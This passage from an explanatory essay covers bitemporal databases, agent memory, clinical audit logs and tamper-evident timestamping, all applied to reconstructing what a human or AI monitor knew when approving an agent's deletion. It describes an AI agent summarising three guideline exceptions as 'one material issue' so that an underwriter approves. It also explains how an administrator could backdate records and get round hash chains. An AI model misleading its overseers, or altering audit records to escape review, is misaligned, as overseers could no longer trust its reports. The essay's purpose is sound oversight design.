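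The clue is not always reliable. In Snodgrass and Ahn's staff list, someone first entered Tom as a full professor, then later changed this to associate professor from the same starting date. The first entry was a mistake, though it had no end date either. Having staff enter a reason with each update, such as "moved today" or "wrong time entered earlier", is safer. A reviewer may need that reason to decide whether someone was slow or made a mistake.

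The usual delay in recording facts also matters. Jensen and Snodgrass's *Temporal Specialization and Generalization* classifies tables by the relation between the two times. A table is "retroactive" if facts are recorded after they become true, like temperature readings that take time to arrive from a chemical experiment. It is "predictive" if facts are recorded before they become true, as when a bank records salary payments before employees can draw the money. Some tables also have a known limit on the delay. If the company knew that staff always entered moves within three hours, an overseer at 14:30 could have relied on the inventory only for the period up to 11:30. On 3 March the customer data arrived at 12:00 and was recorded in the inventory two hours and twenty minutes later, which would have been within that limit.

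A fact can also gain more recorded times as it is copied from one database to another. Suppose the approval system had kept its own copy of the inventory and refreshed it every hour. A row might then have reached the inventory at 14:20 and the copy at 15:00. Jensen and Snodgrass recommend keeping both times, so that users of the copy can still find out what the original held. The copy's time is the relevant one for the overseer because it is closer to what is sometimes called availability time, the period during which a fact was available to the people and systems that used it.

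### Open intervals and "now"

Taken literally, row 1 means that the volume would be scratch for ever. An as-of query for next year, with *r* set to 14:15, would return "scratch", although nobody at the company had forecast that.

Jensen and Snodgrass discuss the same difficulty with an employee whose leaving date nobody knows. They say that recording his job as lasting forever is overly optimistic and certainly false. They prefer to store a variable, NOW, as the end of the valid time. The database then shows him as employed until 10 June when read on 10 June, and until 11 June when read on 11 June. If news normally takes two days to arrive, the variable can be "now minus two days", with the remaining time marked as probable.

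In recorded time, by contrast, an open end means only that nobody has replaced the row yet, as in rows 4 and 5. A database cannot record its own future contents, so the 1993 glossary restricts *r* to the present and the past. But many systems store an open end as a very late date, such as the year 9999, and a carelessly written query for next month will match it. Software for reviewers should refuse such a query instead of returning today's rows.

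### SQL support and the costs

In 1995 the SQL standards committee accepted a new part of the standard for temporal data, but it cancelled the project in 2001 because its members could not agree. Many of the ideas reappeared in SQL:2011, which lets a designer declare two columns as a period of valid time and two more as a period of recorded time. Böhlen and colleagues explain that users supply the valid times, but the database fills in the recorded times itself and does not let users change them. An administrator with enough access may still be able to backdate an entry, so the record needs further protection.

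With both periods in place, the reviewer's query is short:

```sql
SELECT contents
FROM inventory FOR SYSTEM_TIME AS OF :r
WHERE volume = :volume
  AND valid_from <= :v AND valid_to > :v;
```

The standard also lets a user update a stretch of valid time, and the database automatically divides the affected rows. Staff could have made the 16:00 correction by changing only the two hours from 12:00 to 14:00. The database would have ended row 2 and added one row for "scratch" until 12:00 and another for "customer data" from 12:00 to 14:00, leaving row 3 as it was. This version also has five rows, and it returns the same label as the original for every *v* and *r*. Researchers call two such tables snapshot equivalent.

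The second version is weaker evidence, though, because row 3 stays current with its start time of 14:00, and a reviewer could take this for an arrival time that the company still believed in. Böhlen and colleagues give a commercial example of the same problem. A customer rents a car for two days and then immediately for two more. If the database merges the two intervals, it shows a single four-day rental, which may carry a different fee. A company that wants to know what arrival time its inventory gave for the data should therefore store the arrival as a separate fact.

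Software support has been uneven. In their 2018 survey, Böhlen and colleagues found that IBM was the first to build the standard's temporal features into its database, and that it supported both kinds of time. Microsoft's SQL Server supported only recorded time, so a company using it had to manage valid time in ordinary columns. PostgreSQL had a data type for intervals and operations for comparing them, but its users had to build the rest with add-ons or their own code. The slides in *Temporal Databases* list several add-ons that maintain the recorded times automatically.

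How long a database keeps its past states can differ even between versions of one product. Oracle introduced queries on past states in 2001 but relied on temporary storage for them until 2007, when it began to record changes in a more lasting form. A reviewer working in June needs to know that the database still has the states from March.

The obvious drawback is storage. An ordinary inventory needs one row for the volume, while the bi-temporal one has five after two edits and can only grow, because no row is ever deleted. Keeping a full copy of the table after every change would take far more space, as Snodgrass and Ahn pointed out, since most rows stay the same from one change to the next. Intervals avoid this duplication. DB2 also keeps current and past rows in separate tables, so everyday queries don't have to search the past rows.

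Complicated queries take up more of programmers' time than storage does. SQL treats a period as a single unit, so February to July and May to July are different values, even though they share three months. To add up a department's budget when its projects overlap, a programmer therefore has to split the periods into matching pieces first. In an example from Böhlen and colleagues, one project has 200,000 to spend from February to July and another has 180,000 from May to July. Half of the first budget falls in each three-month period, so the correct totals are 100,000 for February to April and 280,000 for May to July.

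A reviewer can mostly avoid this work. To reconstruct one decision, the reviewer fixes a single pair of times, which reduces each table to an ordinary snapshot. The reviewer can then combine the inventory at 14:30 with the list of authorised approvers at 14:30 as if neither table had any history. Questions about a whole period are harder. An example is how many hours in March the inventory was wrong about at least one volume.

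### Replaying a list of changes

Some systems store each change and work out the current state from those changes, which is called event sourcing. For 3 March, the stored sequence would have three entries: "scratch from 1 March", recorded on 1 March; "customer data from 14:00", recorded at 14:20; and "the arrival time was 12:00, not 14:00", recorded at 16:00. To find what the inventory held at 14:30, the software starts with an empty inventory and applies only the two entries recorded by then.

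The result is the same as rows 2 and 3. This is expected, since Jensen and Snodgrass treat events and states as two ways of expressing the same information. An event starts or ends a state, and a state implies the events at either end of it. They describe a bi-temporal design by Jensen that stores a backlog of insertions and deletions, and conclude that the choice between such a backlog and a table of states is a matter of performance.

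The two approaches give the same answer only if each entry contains both times, the sequence is complete, and the software replays the entries in the order in which it recorded them. If it sorts them by valid time instead, the 16:00 correction moves to 12:00, and a replay up to 14:30 includes it. The replay then shows customer data on the volume from noon, although nobody could have learned this from the inventory at 14:30.

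Replaying the entries can also give a wrong result if the program that interprets them has changed. Suppose that in May the company changes its software so that any volume without a recent backup counts as "unknown" instead of "scratch". If a reviewer replays the March entries in June with the new program, the inventory for 14:15 may come out as "unknown", although the overseer's screen showed "scratch". The company has to keep the old program with the entries, or store the resulting states too. A replay must not fetch information from other systems, since they will return today's values.

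For a company that already uses event sourcing, adding the missing time to each entry is probably easier than building a new database. Replaying years of entries for every question is slow, but the software can save the state at intervals and start from the last state it saved before *r*.

### Memory for agents

Builders of AI agents have faced the same problem, because an agent that works over many sessions needs to remember facts that change. Some designs from 2026, including the post-graph-rag database, keep the two times separate. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) treats the two times as equal.

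LEDGER is a memory for coding agents. A language model extracts candidate facts from conversations, documents and tool output, and fixed rules decide which value is current. Islam and colleagues define valid time and recording time separately, but assume that a value becomes true when somebody states it. LEDGER does not read dates in the text, so if a user writes "we migrated last Tuesday", it gives the migration the date of the message.

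On 3 March, LEDGER would have stored "scratch" until 14:20 and "customer data" from 14:20. The 16:00 message would not have changed those times, because it repeats the value LEDGER already holds. Under the rules, LEDGER would only add the message to the list of sources for that value. A query about 14:30 would return "customer data", as the inventory did, and a query about 13:00 would return "scratch", however long after the correction someone asked. Jensen and Snodgrass call a table "degenerate" if its two times always coincide. They consider this perfectly adequate where staff update the table the moment anything changes, but it does not suit a case that depends on a late entry and a correction.

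This simplification may do little harm to an agent's daily work, which mostly needs the current value. On simulated coding projects that the researchers had not used during development, a version of LEDGER that can also search the original conversations answered 91.1% of questions correctly, compared with 83.3% for giving the model the entire history each time. The researchers built these projects themselves, however, and on a public set of long chats the two methods tied at 74.8%, though LEDGER needed only about 1% as much text.

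LEDGER also erases a fact's past values when a user asks it to forget that fact, keeping only a marker that something was there. That protects the user's privacy, but if an overseer had relied on one of those values, a reviewer could no longer recover it from the memory.

### The Federal Reserve and its revised figures

The best-known evidence on how often the second time changes a verdict comes from economics, where agencies revise official statistics for years. Economists call the figures as they stood on a particular date a "vintage", which is equivalent to the result of an as-of query with *r* set to that date.

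In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a simple rule for the interest rate that the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, should set:

*i* = *π* + 0.5*y* + 0.5(*π* − 2) + 2

Here *i* is the interest rate, *π* is inflation, and *y* is the output gap, the percentage by which the economy is producing more than it can sustain. Taylor found that the rule matched the Fed's decisions from 1987 to 1992 quite closely, but he used figures published after the decisions were made.

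Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Fed, repeated the exercise in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (2001), using the figures the Fed's staff had at the time. The rule's recommendations differed considerably from those based on revised data, and they matched the Fed's decisions less well. With inflation at 4% and no output gap, the rule gives an interest rate of 7%, but if the staff believe that output is 4% below its sustainable level, it gives 5%. If revised data later show that there was no gap, a rate of 5% will look two points too low, even though the bank followed the rule exactly.

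Orphanides went on to argue that something like this happened in the 1970s, when US inflation was high. With revised data, the Fed's interest rates look much too low. They look much closer to Taylor's rule with the official estimates available at the time, which showed far more spare capacity in the economy than later estimates did. On this view, the Fed's mistake was to trust a bad estimate of the gap, not to care too little about inflation.

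Other economists disputed the conclusion. Taylor replied that serious analysts in the 1970s had already stopped trusting the official estimates of the gap. As in the 3 March example, a figure can be on file when a decision is made without being what the decision-maker believed. Jean Boivin (2006) also used the data of the time and still found that the Fed had responded only weakly to inflation in the second half of the 1970s. Judging a decision by the data available when it was made removes an unfair comparison, but it does not necessarily clear the person under review.

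The record also needs to keep the figures calculated from the raw statistics, not only old copies of the statistics themselves. Orphanides and Simon van Norden (2002) found that later revisions to estimates of the output gap were about as large as the gap itself. Most of the revision came from recalculating the economy's long-term trend once later quarters were known, rather than from changes to the published statistics. A reviewer who runs today's method on the old statistics may therefore get a figure that nobody saw at the time. Similarly, if an approval screen displays a risk score that software has calculated from the inventory, the reviewer needs the stored score to know what the overseer saw.

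## Recording what actually reached the overseer

An inventory may fail to preserve other parts of an approval screen besides the risk score, as it did with the label on 3 March. With both times set to 14:30, the as-of query returns "customer data", but the overseer's screen showed "scratch". The two can differ because recorded time describes what the database held, which isn't necessarily what the overseer saw.

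A reviewer can get the right label by querying the inventory as of 14:15, when the approval system built the screen, but only if the system recorded that time. Otherwise the reviewer has the inventory's complete history but cannot tell which version the overseer saw.

### Adding more times to each fact

Medical database researchers know this problem well, because doctors often act on information days before anyone enters it. *Data Models with Multiple Temporal Dimensions* (Combi and Montanari, 2001) gives the example of Mary, who has a severe headache from 1 October 1997. A physician sees her on 7 October, gives her a drug on 9 October and enters her history into the database on 10 October. Someone who took the recorded time as the time the physician learned of the headache would wrongly conclude that the physician gave her the drug a day before knowing about it.

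Combi and Montanari therefore add availability time, the interval during which an information system has a fact and treats it as correct. Their "information system" includes an organisation's people as well as its computers, so Mary's headache became available on 7 October. The interval can also end before the database is corrected. The physician discovered on 20 October that the database had the wrong date for the injury that caused the headache, but did not correct it until 21 October.

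In addition to valid time and recorded time, a record can include event time, which is when something happened in the world to start or end a fact. Suppose a hospital database shows that a physician has held a higher rank since 1 October, and that someone recorded this on 1 November. Either the promotion happened on 1 October and the clerk recorded it a month late, or the hospital decided on 1 November to backdate it. The valid and recorded times are the same in both cases, but the event time is 1 October in the first and 1 November in the second. This matters to a reviewer judging a decision made on 15 October, because in the backdated case the promotion had not yet happened and the overseer could not have known about it.

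A fact sometimes needs more than one event time. In another of their examples, a physician decides at 8:00 to give an anaesthetic drug from 10:00 to 14:00, then decides at 11:00 to stop it early. The row for that treatment needs both decision times, or one of the decisions is missing from the record.

Database researchers also use the term "decision time" to mean the time when someone in the organisation decided a fact. If a hospital manager decides on 21 December to raise salaries from 1 December, the decision time is 21 December. Combi and Montanari treat decision time as a special case in which event time and availability time coincide, because the organisation knows its own decisions immediately. The decision time for the fact "the overseer approved the deletion" is 14:30, which matches the ordinary meaning of the term.

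The fact "the volume holds customer data" would have these times on 3 March:

| Time | Starts at |
|---|---|
| Valid time | 12:00 |
| Event time | 12:00, when staff moved the data |
| Availability time | 12:00, because the staff who moved the data knew about it |
| Recorded time | 14:20 |

Availability time is a worse guide than recorded time to what the overseer knew. It starts when anyone in the organisation becomes aware of the fact, which works when one physician sees the patient, prescribes the drug and updates the database. At this company, one group moved the data and someone else approved the deletion, so the company would need a separate availability time for each person. In practice, it could get those times only by recording what reached each of them.

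The extra times help in judging decisions, one of the purposes Combi and Montanari suggest. In *Temporal Clinical Databases*, the textbook slides by Combi, Keravnou-Papailiou and Shahar include a query for patients with high blood pressure according to what people believed on 8 July 2008. The query uses the latest version of the database but selects rows by availability time, so it can include facts that someone knew that day but entered later.

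In an example from the same slides, a physician prescribed 50 mg of atenolol a day for a patient named Hubbard on 30 June, but the database entry said 5 mg. The physician corrected the dose on 17 July, after the treatment had ended. The corrected row is marked as available from 12 July, when the physician learned that Hubbard had stopped taking the drug. The only atenolol row marked as available on 8 July is the mistaken one, so a reviewer who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the physician believed the dose was 5 mg.

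Unlike recorded times, availability times have to come from people. Combi and colleagues accept that later entries can revise what the database shows about earlier knowledge. An overseer under investigation could therefore enter a convenient time, so a reviewer should treat availability times as statements by whoever entered them.

More time axes also make the database harder to use. Combi's *Managing multiple time dimensions in clinical databases* describes T4SQL, a query language that lets users say how to treat each time and applies default rules to the ones they leave out. Even with this help, one of the book's queries needs revision, according to a footnote in the textbook slides. In 2001, Combi and Montanari were still looking for efficient ways to index four kinds of time. Their model also has no place for something that a person knew but nobody entered, such as a colleague's remark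 over lunch.

For approvals, it is probably simpler to keep only two times in the inventory and separately log what the approval system showed to whom. Software can supply the times in that log.

### Defining what each party could know

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* gives a formal account of the gap between a database and the people or programs that use it. An observation function, obs*ᵢ*, takes the state *s* of the whole system and returns the part that reaches party *i*. If two states produce the same observation, the party cannot tell them apart. The party knows a statement *φ* only if *φ* is true in every state that fits the observation:

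K*ᵢ*(*φ*) holds in *s* if *φ* is true in every *s′* with obs*ᵢ*(*s′*) = obs*ᵢ*(*s*)

At 14:30 the overseer had a page from 14:15 that labelled the volume "scratch". The page was consistent with the volume being scratch and also with the actual state, in which customer data had arrived at 12:00, so the overseer did not know that the volume held customer data. By the same definition, they would not have known that it was scratch even if the label had been right, because the page could not rule out a mistake or a recent change. This definition is very strict, and what the overseer could reasonably believe would usually matter more in a disciplinary review.

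The paper also defines "distributed knowledge", which is what a group would know if its members pooled their observations. From 12:00, the staff who moved the data and the overseer had distributed knowledge of the customer data. People often mean only this when they say "the company knew", and it can be true even if the overseer has no idea.

The definition can credit a human overseer with too much knowledge or too little. It assumes that a party draws every conclusion that follows from an observation, so an overseer who receives a 400-page log "knows" everything in it. Hossain and colleagues' reviewers did not always draw those conclusions, even with all the facts on the screen. The definition also counts only information that travels along the system's known connections, so it would leave out the lunchtime remark.

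The paper then adds valid time and recorded time, and claims that a party's past belief state is "exactly reconstructible" from a history that never overwrites anything. This is true almost by definition, because the paper uses "belief state" to mean the result of an as-of query. But the query returns what the store contained, which matches what the party observed only if the party saw everything in the store at that moment. On 3 March, this method would attribute "customer data" to the overseer.

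The paper's software handles this better than the formula does. Before each stage of a workflow runs, the software can query the memory on that stage's behalf and pass on the results with the query and the time of the reading. An auditor can then repeat the query for the time of the reading instead of the time of the decision. For 3 March, the auditor would use 14:15, which returns "scratch". The auditor can therefore reconstruct exactly which stored facts reached a party in this way. If that party is human, the auditor still has to work out what the person believed, because the method only recovers what the system delivered.

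### What to keep for each approval

The most important item is the display record, a stored copy or fingerprint of exactly what the system put before the overseer, with the time it was produced. The company can keep other evidence with it:

| What to keep | What it would show for 3 March | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Display record | The word "scratch" | What information the overseer had in front of them |
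| Data age | The system read the inventory at 14:15, 15 minutes before the approval | Whether the screen was stale and whether the overseer could tell |
| Items opened | Whether the overseer opened a file listing or the volume's history | What else they may have seen |
| Time spent | When the screen appeared and when the overseer clicked | Whether they had time to read it |
| Warnings shown | Any notice that the label might be out of date | Whether they had a reason to check |
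| Information one click away | "Customer data", if the screen had a refresh button | What a careful person would have found |
| The agent's summary | How the agent described the volume | Whether the agent misled the overseer |

A fingerprint is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. It takes up little space, but nobody can rebuild the screen from it. If the company has kept the page's template, a reviewer can produce one version that says "scratch" and another that says "customer data", and see which one's fingerprint matches the recorded one. That works only if every other detail is identical, including any clock on the page, so storing a full copy is safer.

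The age of the data depends on when the system read the inventory, which may differ from when the screen appeared. If the approval system had prepared the page at 14:15 and the overseer had opened it at 14:29, someone relying on a log of screen openings would wrongly conclude that the information was one minute old.

Information that was one click away matters when judging what the overseer should have known (constructive knowledge). The inventory can return what a refresh would have shown, but not whether the screen had a refresh button that day, so the company also needs to keep old versions of the interface.

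### The facts behind an approval

An agent's summary can be misleading even if each statement in it is defensible. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti et al., 2026) gives the example of an insurance application, submission 8871, for commercial property worth $8.2 million. Software finds three separate exceptions to the insurer's guidelines. The agent summarises them as "one material issue" and recommends accepting the application. A junior underwriter relies on the summary and approves it, although the rules require a senior underwriter for a property of this value.

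The proposed control system stores the three exceptions as facts and the agent's summary as an assertion, so neither replaces the other. If the log kept only the summary, a reviewer could not see what the summary had left out.

A senior underwriter then reviews all three exceptions and gives a valid approval. Before the insurer commits itself, an inspection company reports a fourth exception. The earlier approval is still on file and genuine, but the senior underwriter based it on only three exceptions.

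The system detects this using a decision read set, a list of every input to the decision. Each entry gives the fact or rule, its value at the time and the version that applied. When a new event changes something on the list, the system marks the decision as stale and re-evaluates the case before the agent can act. Unrelated events have no effect. A stale decision stays stale even if the old value returns, because the intervening change is still in the log.

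The list lets a reviewer easily compare the data a decision was based on with what the database held later. If the read set for the 3 March approval contained "scratch, as read at 14:15", a reviewer who compared it with the inventory at 14:30 would see the mismatch immediately. The same comparison just before the deletion could have prevented it.

But a read set may include facts the approver never read. In Bhadane and colleagues' example, the read set for the junior underwriter's approval contains all three exceptions, although the underwriter relied on the one-line summary. Software that filled in the read set from the inventory at 14:30 on 3 March would list "customer data" beside the overseer's name. The read set should therefore come from the display record, or the log should separate the facts on file from those shown on screen.

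Bhadane and colleagues tested the design on 42 cases they had written themselves. It caught all 15 approvals that later events had invalidated, stopping 14 of the actions in advance and compensating for one that had already taken effect. The comparison system caught none, but they had deliberately built it not to check again. Proposed actions sent to a human rose from 5 to 14 out of 43, so this kind of checking could add a good deal to overseers' work. The checking also depends on a complete list of inputs. If someone leaves the volume's contents off the list, a change to them will not make the approval stale.

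### What hospital logs reveal about reading

Hospitals provide the best evidence on whether logs of items opened and time spent are accurate, because certified record systems in the US have to log when users view, edit or print any part of a patient's record. *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* gives sample entries, each with a staff number, a patient number, an action and a time. One entry records the action "chart review medications tab selected". It shows who opened the tab and when, but not which drugs the tab listed or whether the person looked at them.

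Logs seem to record times accurately. In *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, observers timed 101 clinic visits and compared their notes with the logs. The times of events such as checking in and logging on differed by a minute or less on average, though some visits varied more. An error of that size would not matter on 3 March, when ten minutes passed between the inventory update and the approval, but it could if the overseer had clicked at 14:21, closer to the update.

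A record that an alert was delivered and opened does not reliably show who saw it. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* (Amroze, Field and colleagues, 2019) traced 799 medication alerts sent to 75 primary care physicians. The intended physician opened 78.5% of them, and colleagues or other staff opened the rest. A reviewer who assumed that the intended physician had seen every opened alert would have been wrong for about one in five.

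Amroze and colleagues could also track what the intended physician did next in 616 cases. In about a third of them, the physician went straight to the patient's record. The other alerts stayed on the screen for a median of 15 seconds. Some of those physicians may have read the alert and sensibly decided that it needed no action, while others may have hardly looked at it. The log is the same in both cases.

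Reading time is hard to measure because people do not click while they read. In *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022) reviewed 102 studies and found many different rules for deciding when a user was active. One software company stops counting after five seconds without a click or keystroke, while some researchers allow five minutes. Suppose an overseer scrolls down a page at 14:28 and clicks "approve" at 14:30. The five-second rule would count almost none of those two minutes as activity, while the five-minute rule would count all of them, even if the overseer had been away from the screen.

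Only eight of the 102 studies reported checking their measures against another source, and just one of those used screen recordings. *Characterization of Electronic Health Record Use Outside Scheduled Clinic Hours* takes a more favourable view, arguing that access logs are valid for assessing actions in the record because they agree with direct observation and physicians' own reports. This reasonably supports using logs as evidence of actions, but not of what a physician read or understood, which neither a log nor an observer across the room can establish.

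Logs can still be strong evidence that someone did *not* open something. Chen, Hribar and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic*, examined 9,775 follow-up visits to an eye clinic. The ophthalmologists opened a median of one note per visit, and on average 2.6% of the notes available. It would be badly wrong to presume that a professional in that clinic knew everything in the file. But inferring from a log that someone did not see the information depends on the log covering every way of seeing it, including printouts and a colleague's screen.

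A company also has to know what its log entries mean. Amroze and colleagues had to create simulated patients and ask a physician to open alerts and click through the records so that a data manager could see which codes appeared. To find out how full a physician's inbox was when an alert arrived, they collected a year of earlier messages and removed those the physician had already dealt with. They recommend planning for this work before a study starts. A company that uses agents could likewise run test approvals and check that the log records them correctly before anything goes wrong.

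### Attention, understanding and conversation

Eye tracking gets closer to showing what someone looked at. In *Leveraging Eye Tracking to Prioritize Relevant Medical Record Data*, King, Cooper and colleagues (2020) fitted a cheap eye tracker to a monitor while intensive care physicians reviewed patients' records. They counted an item as viewed if the physician's gaze stayed on it for at least a quarter of a second, roughly as long as the eye rests on one point during reading. The tracker recorded only positions on the monitor, so the software also had to log where each item was as the physician scrolled. They discarded 44 of 178 cases because the tracking was incomplete or the physician had skipped part of the task.

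An overseer's employer could do the same, though many staff would object to having their eyes monitored all day. But a quarter-second gaze at the word "scratch" would show only that the overseer had probably seen it, not whether they believed it or understood that the label might be out of date.

Spoken information often goes unrecorded. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* reports a comparison of medical records with audio recordings of consultations. The records included 83% of the blood pressure measurements, but only 31% of the advice about smoking and 29% of the advice about alcohol. If a colleague warned the overseer over lunch about the volume, the warning will not appear in the approval log, so the absence of an entry is very weak evidence that nobody said anything.

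An overseer's own notes on what they checked may not reliably fill these gaps. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared emergency doctors' notes with what observers saw and heard during 180 visits. The observers could confirm only 38.5% of the groups of symptoms the doctors had recorded asking about, and 53.2% of the body systems they had recorded examining. The study covered just nine trainee doctors, and the observers may have missed some checks. Still, a tick in a "contents checked" box on an approval form is better evidence that the overseer reported checking the contents than that they did check them.

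### When the overseer is an AI monitor

An AI monitor leaves better evidence in some respects, because it receives its information about a request as input, and the company can store all of that input.

| Question | Human overseer | AI monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company store what it presented? | Yes, with a display record | Yes, if it keeps the final input |
| Could other information have played a part? | Yes, including conversations and memories | Yes, through the model's training or any tools it can use |
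| Does the record show what the overseer took in? | No | No, but a reviewer can change part of the input and test the effect |
| Can a reviewer repeat the decision? | Not fairly, since the person now knows the outcome | Roughly, while the same version is available |

The monitor may receive much less text than the company meant to provide. A language model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, its context window. If the agent's trace is too long, software may cut or summarize it before it reaches the monitor. A log that lists the original documents would then overstate what the monitor had. The company should store the text exactly as it entered the model, including the instructions and any tool outputs.

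*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* uses a result from information theory to describe this loss. Let *S* be everything the sender has, obs(*S*) the part that arrives, and *r* the result that the receiver needs. If *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another, then:

*I*(obs(*S*); *r*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *r*)

The receiver cannot learn more about *r* from the message than the sender's full information contains, and usually learns less. Suppose the agent has a list of 40 files named after customers, and the monitor receives only "40 files on a scratch volume". The monitor can't recover the names from that message, however capable it is. According to the paper, limited context windows make such losses typical, and the losses can build up when information passes through several agents.

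The same input may also lead to an approval on one run and a refusal on the next, because language models usually choose each piece of text at random from several likely options. If a reviewer reruns the 3 March request 100 times and the monitor approves it 80 times, the reviewer learns roughly how the monitor tends to respond, but not what it decided that day. The company therefore has to store the original answer too.

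Repeated runs can help show what influenced the monitor, although nobody can run the same test on the human overseer of 3 March. The reviewer could change "scratch" to "customer data" and run the request another 100 times. If approvals fell from 80 to 2, the label clearly mattered. If they stayed at about 80, the label probably had little effect, even though it was in the monitor's input.

Bhadane and colleagues reconstruct decisions without rerunning the models. Their system logs each model's output as a fixed value, then applies fixed rules to it. They repeated each test case three times and got identical results. A reviewer can therefore use the replay to establish exactly how the system acted on a monitor's verdict, but not why the monitor reached it.

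Testing the monitor requires the same model, but many companies use models that another company hosts and may later withdraw. A newer version is in effect a different overseer, so its refusal of the 3 March request would not prove that the old one should have refused. The company should record the exact version and settings with each decision, because a product name can refer to several versions over time. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can also keep a copy. Otherwise, the stored input and answer may be the only evidence left by the time a dispute reaches court.

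## Making the recorded times trustworthy and keeping the record

If the dispute over the 3 March deletion reaches court, somebody will probably ask who could have changed the records since then. The company under review also runs the inventory. An as-of query selects rows by their recorded times, so it is only as reliable as those times.

An administrator who wants to protect the overseer could change the recorded time of the first update from 14:20 to 14:40. The edit would affect only three rows, and the query for 14:30 would then return "scratch". It would appear that the overseer would have learned nothing new by refreshing, so skipping the refresh would no longer look negligent. Changing 14:20 to 14:10 would instead harm the designers of the approval system, because their software would appear to have shown "scratch" five minutes after the inventory had changed.

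Snodgrass, Yao and Collberg (2004), in *Tamper Detection in Audit Logs*, plan for an attacker who has full control of the database server, including its time stamps and its audit log. The attacker may be an employee or even an auditor. They cite Enron and WorldCom, where they say supposedly independent auditors helped the companies hide expenses and invent revenue.

### Keeping users away from times and old entries

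The simplest protection is to let only the database set recorded times, as SQL:2011 requires. Snodgrass and colleagues' design does the same and normally hides these times from applications. This restriction stops ordinary users from backdating an entry, but it doesn't stop an administrator who can edit the database's files or reset the server's clock.

Append-only storage allows new entries but no changes to old ones. Write-once optical disks and printers with continuous paper are traditional forms. They work only while an attacker can't get at the equipment, so some companies also send each entry to machines elsewhere. Append-only storage can show that an entry hasn't changed since it arrived, but not that the entry was true or that staff sent it promptly.

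*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect a log that has to stay on an untrusted machine. The machine seals each entry with a secret key, calculates the next key from it, and destroys the old one. Someone who takes over the machine at 17:00 gets only the current key, which does not let them read or rewrite the 14:20 entry. They could delete the entry, but a trusted machine that holds the first key would detect the deletion the next time the two machines communicate. The method does not protect against someone who already controlled the machine at 14:20, as the company's own administrator probably did.

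### Chaining entries together

A hash is a fingerprint of the kind a company might keep for an approval screen. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed log format for AI agents, uses this rule:

previous hash in entry *n* = SHA-256(entry *n* − 1)

SHA-256 is a common hash function. The software first puts each entry into a fixed layout, so that the same contents always give the same hash. Here are the three changes to the inventory as a chain, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

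| Entry | Contents | Recorded | Hash of the previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scratch from 1 March | 1 March | None |
| 2 | Customer data from 14:00 | 3 March, 14:20 | 7d86 |
| 3 | The arrival time was 12:00, not 14:00 | 3 March, 16:00 | 4e07 |

If the administrator changes 14:20 to 14:40, the hash of entry 2 changes from 4e07 to, say, 91c2. Entry 3 still contains 4e07, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch. The administrator can hide the mismatch by writing 91c2 into entry 3. That changes the hash of entry 3, but no later entry contains the old hash. The administrator could also remove entry 3, and the first two entries would still form a valid chain. A chain is therefore strong evidence only if somebody outside the administrator's control has a copy of the latest hash.

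Checking a long chain means reading all of it. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes it possible to check one entry on its own. The software hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs until only one is left, called the root. With four entries whose hashes are *h*₁ to *h*₄, and a hash function H:

root = H( H(*h*₁, *h*₂), H(*h*₃, *h*₄) )

To prove that entry 2 belongs to the log, the company supplies the entry together with *h*₁ and H(*h*₃, *h*₄). Anyone who already has the root can do the rest of the calculation. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes. The company could show a court the 14:20 entry without disclosing entries about other volumes. But the proof doesn't show whether the company has withheld another entry about the same volume. Snodgrass and colleagues mention an extension of Merkle trees that lets users check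 that a query on unchanging data has returned every matching record.

### Timestamps from outside the company

Scientists have traditionally dated their ideas by writing them in a notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages, which a notary might occasionally stamp. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) looked for an equivalent method for digital files, which people can alter without leaving a mark.

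A service that keeps dated copies of clients' files might read or lose them. Haber and Stornetta solve both problems by having the client send only a hash, which the service signs together with the date and returns as a certificate, so the service has nothing to store. The service could still collude with a client and sign a false date, so they also make each certificate include information from the previous request.

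This linking makes it hard for the service to backdate or postdate a record. To backdate a display record to 14:15, it would have to fit the record's hash into certificates it had already issued to other clients. To postdate one, it would need requests that had not yet arrived. The only remaining way to cheat is to fabricate a chain of certificates long enough to exhaust anyone who checks it.

Publishing the latest hash in a newspaper makes that trick much harder, because a forger would have to change every surviving copy. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), the company Surety has used this method since 1995, and photographs from 2018 show Haber with the current hash in the *New York Times*.

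Haber and Stornetta's other scheme relies on signatures from users instead of a central service. The file's hash determines which *k* users must sign, effectively at random, and each of them signs the hash together with the time. If half of all users are dishonest and *k* is 40, a forger has to try an average of 2⁴⁰ hashes (about a trillion) to find one for which all 40 signers would lie.

Haber and Stornetta point out that if time can pass between creating a document and stamping it, the stamp is evidence only that nobody backdated it. If the company had its record of the approval screen stamped at 14:16, the record must have existed before the approval at 14:30, but if the stamp came at 17:00, somebody could have made the record up after the deletion.

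A record can also contain evidence that it was not created before its recorded time. Haber and Stornetta's example is a telephone switch that requires information from the previous call before it connects the next one. An approval system could put the latest hash from an outside service into each display record before sending the record to be stamped. The record would then be newer than that hash and older than the stamp.

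*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) defines a standard way to request a timestamp. The client sends a hash of the file, and a time-stamping authority returns a signed token containing the hash, the time and a serial number. The authority never sees the file and does not check whether its contents are true. The protocol does not require timestamps to be linked to one another, so a reviewer has to trust the authority's honesty, clock and signing key. An organisation may run its own authority for internal purposes, but a token from that authority would add little in a dispute about the organisation's honesty.

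### Sealing a whole database

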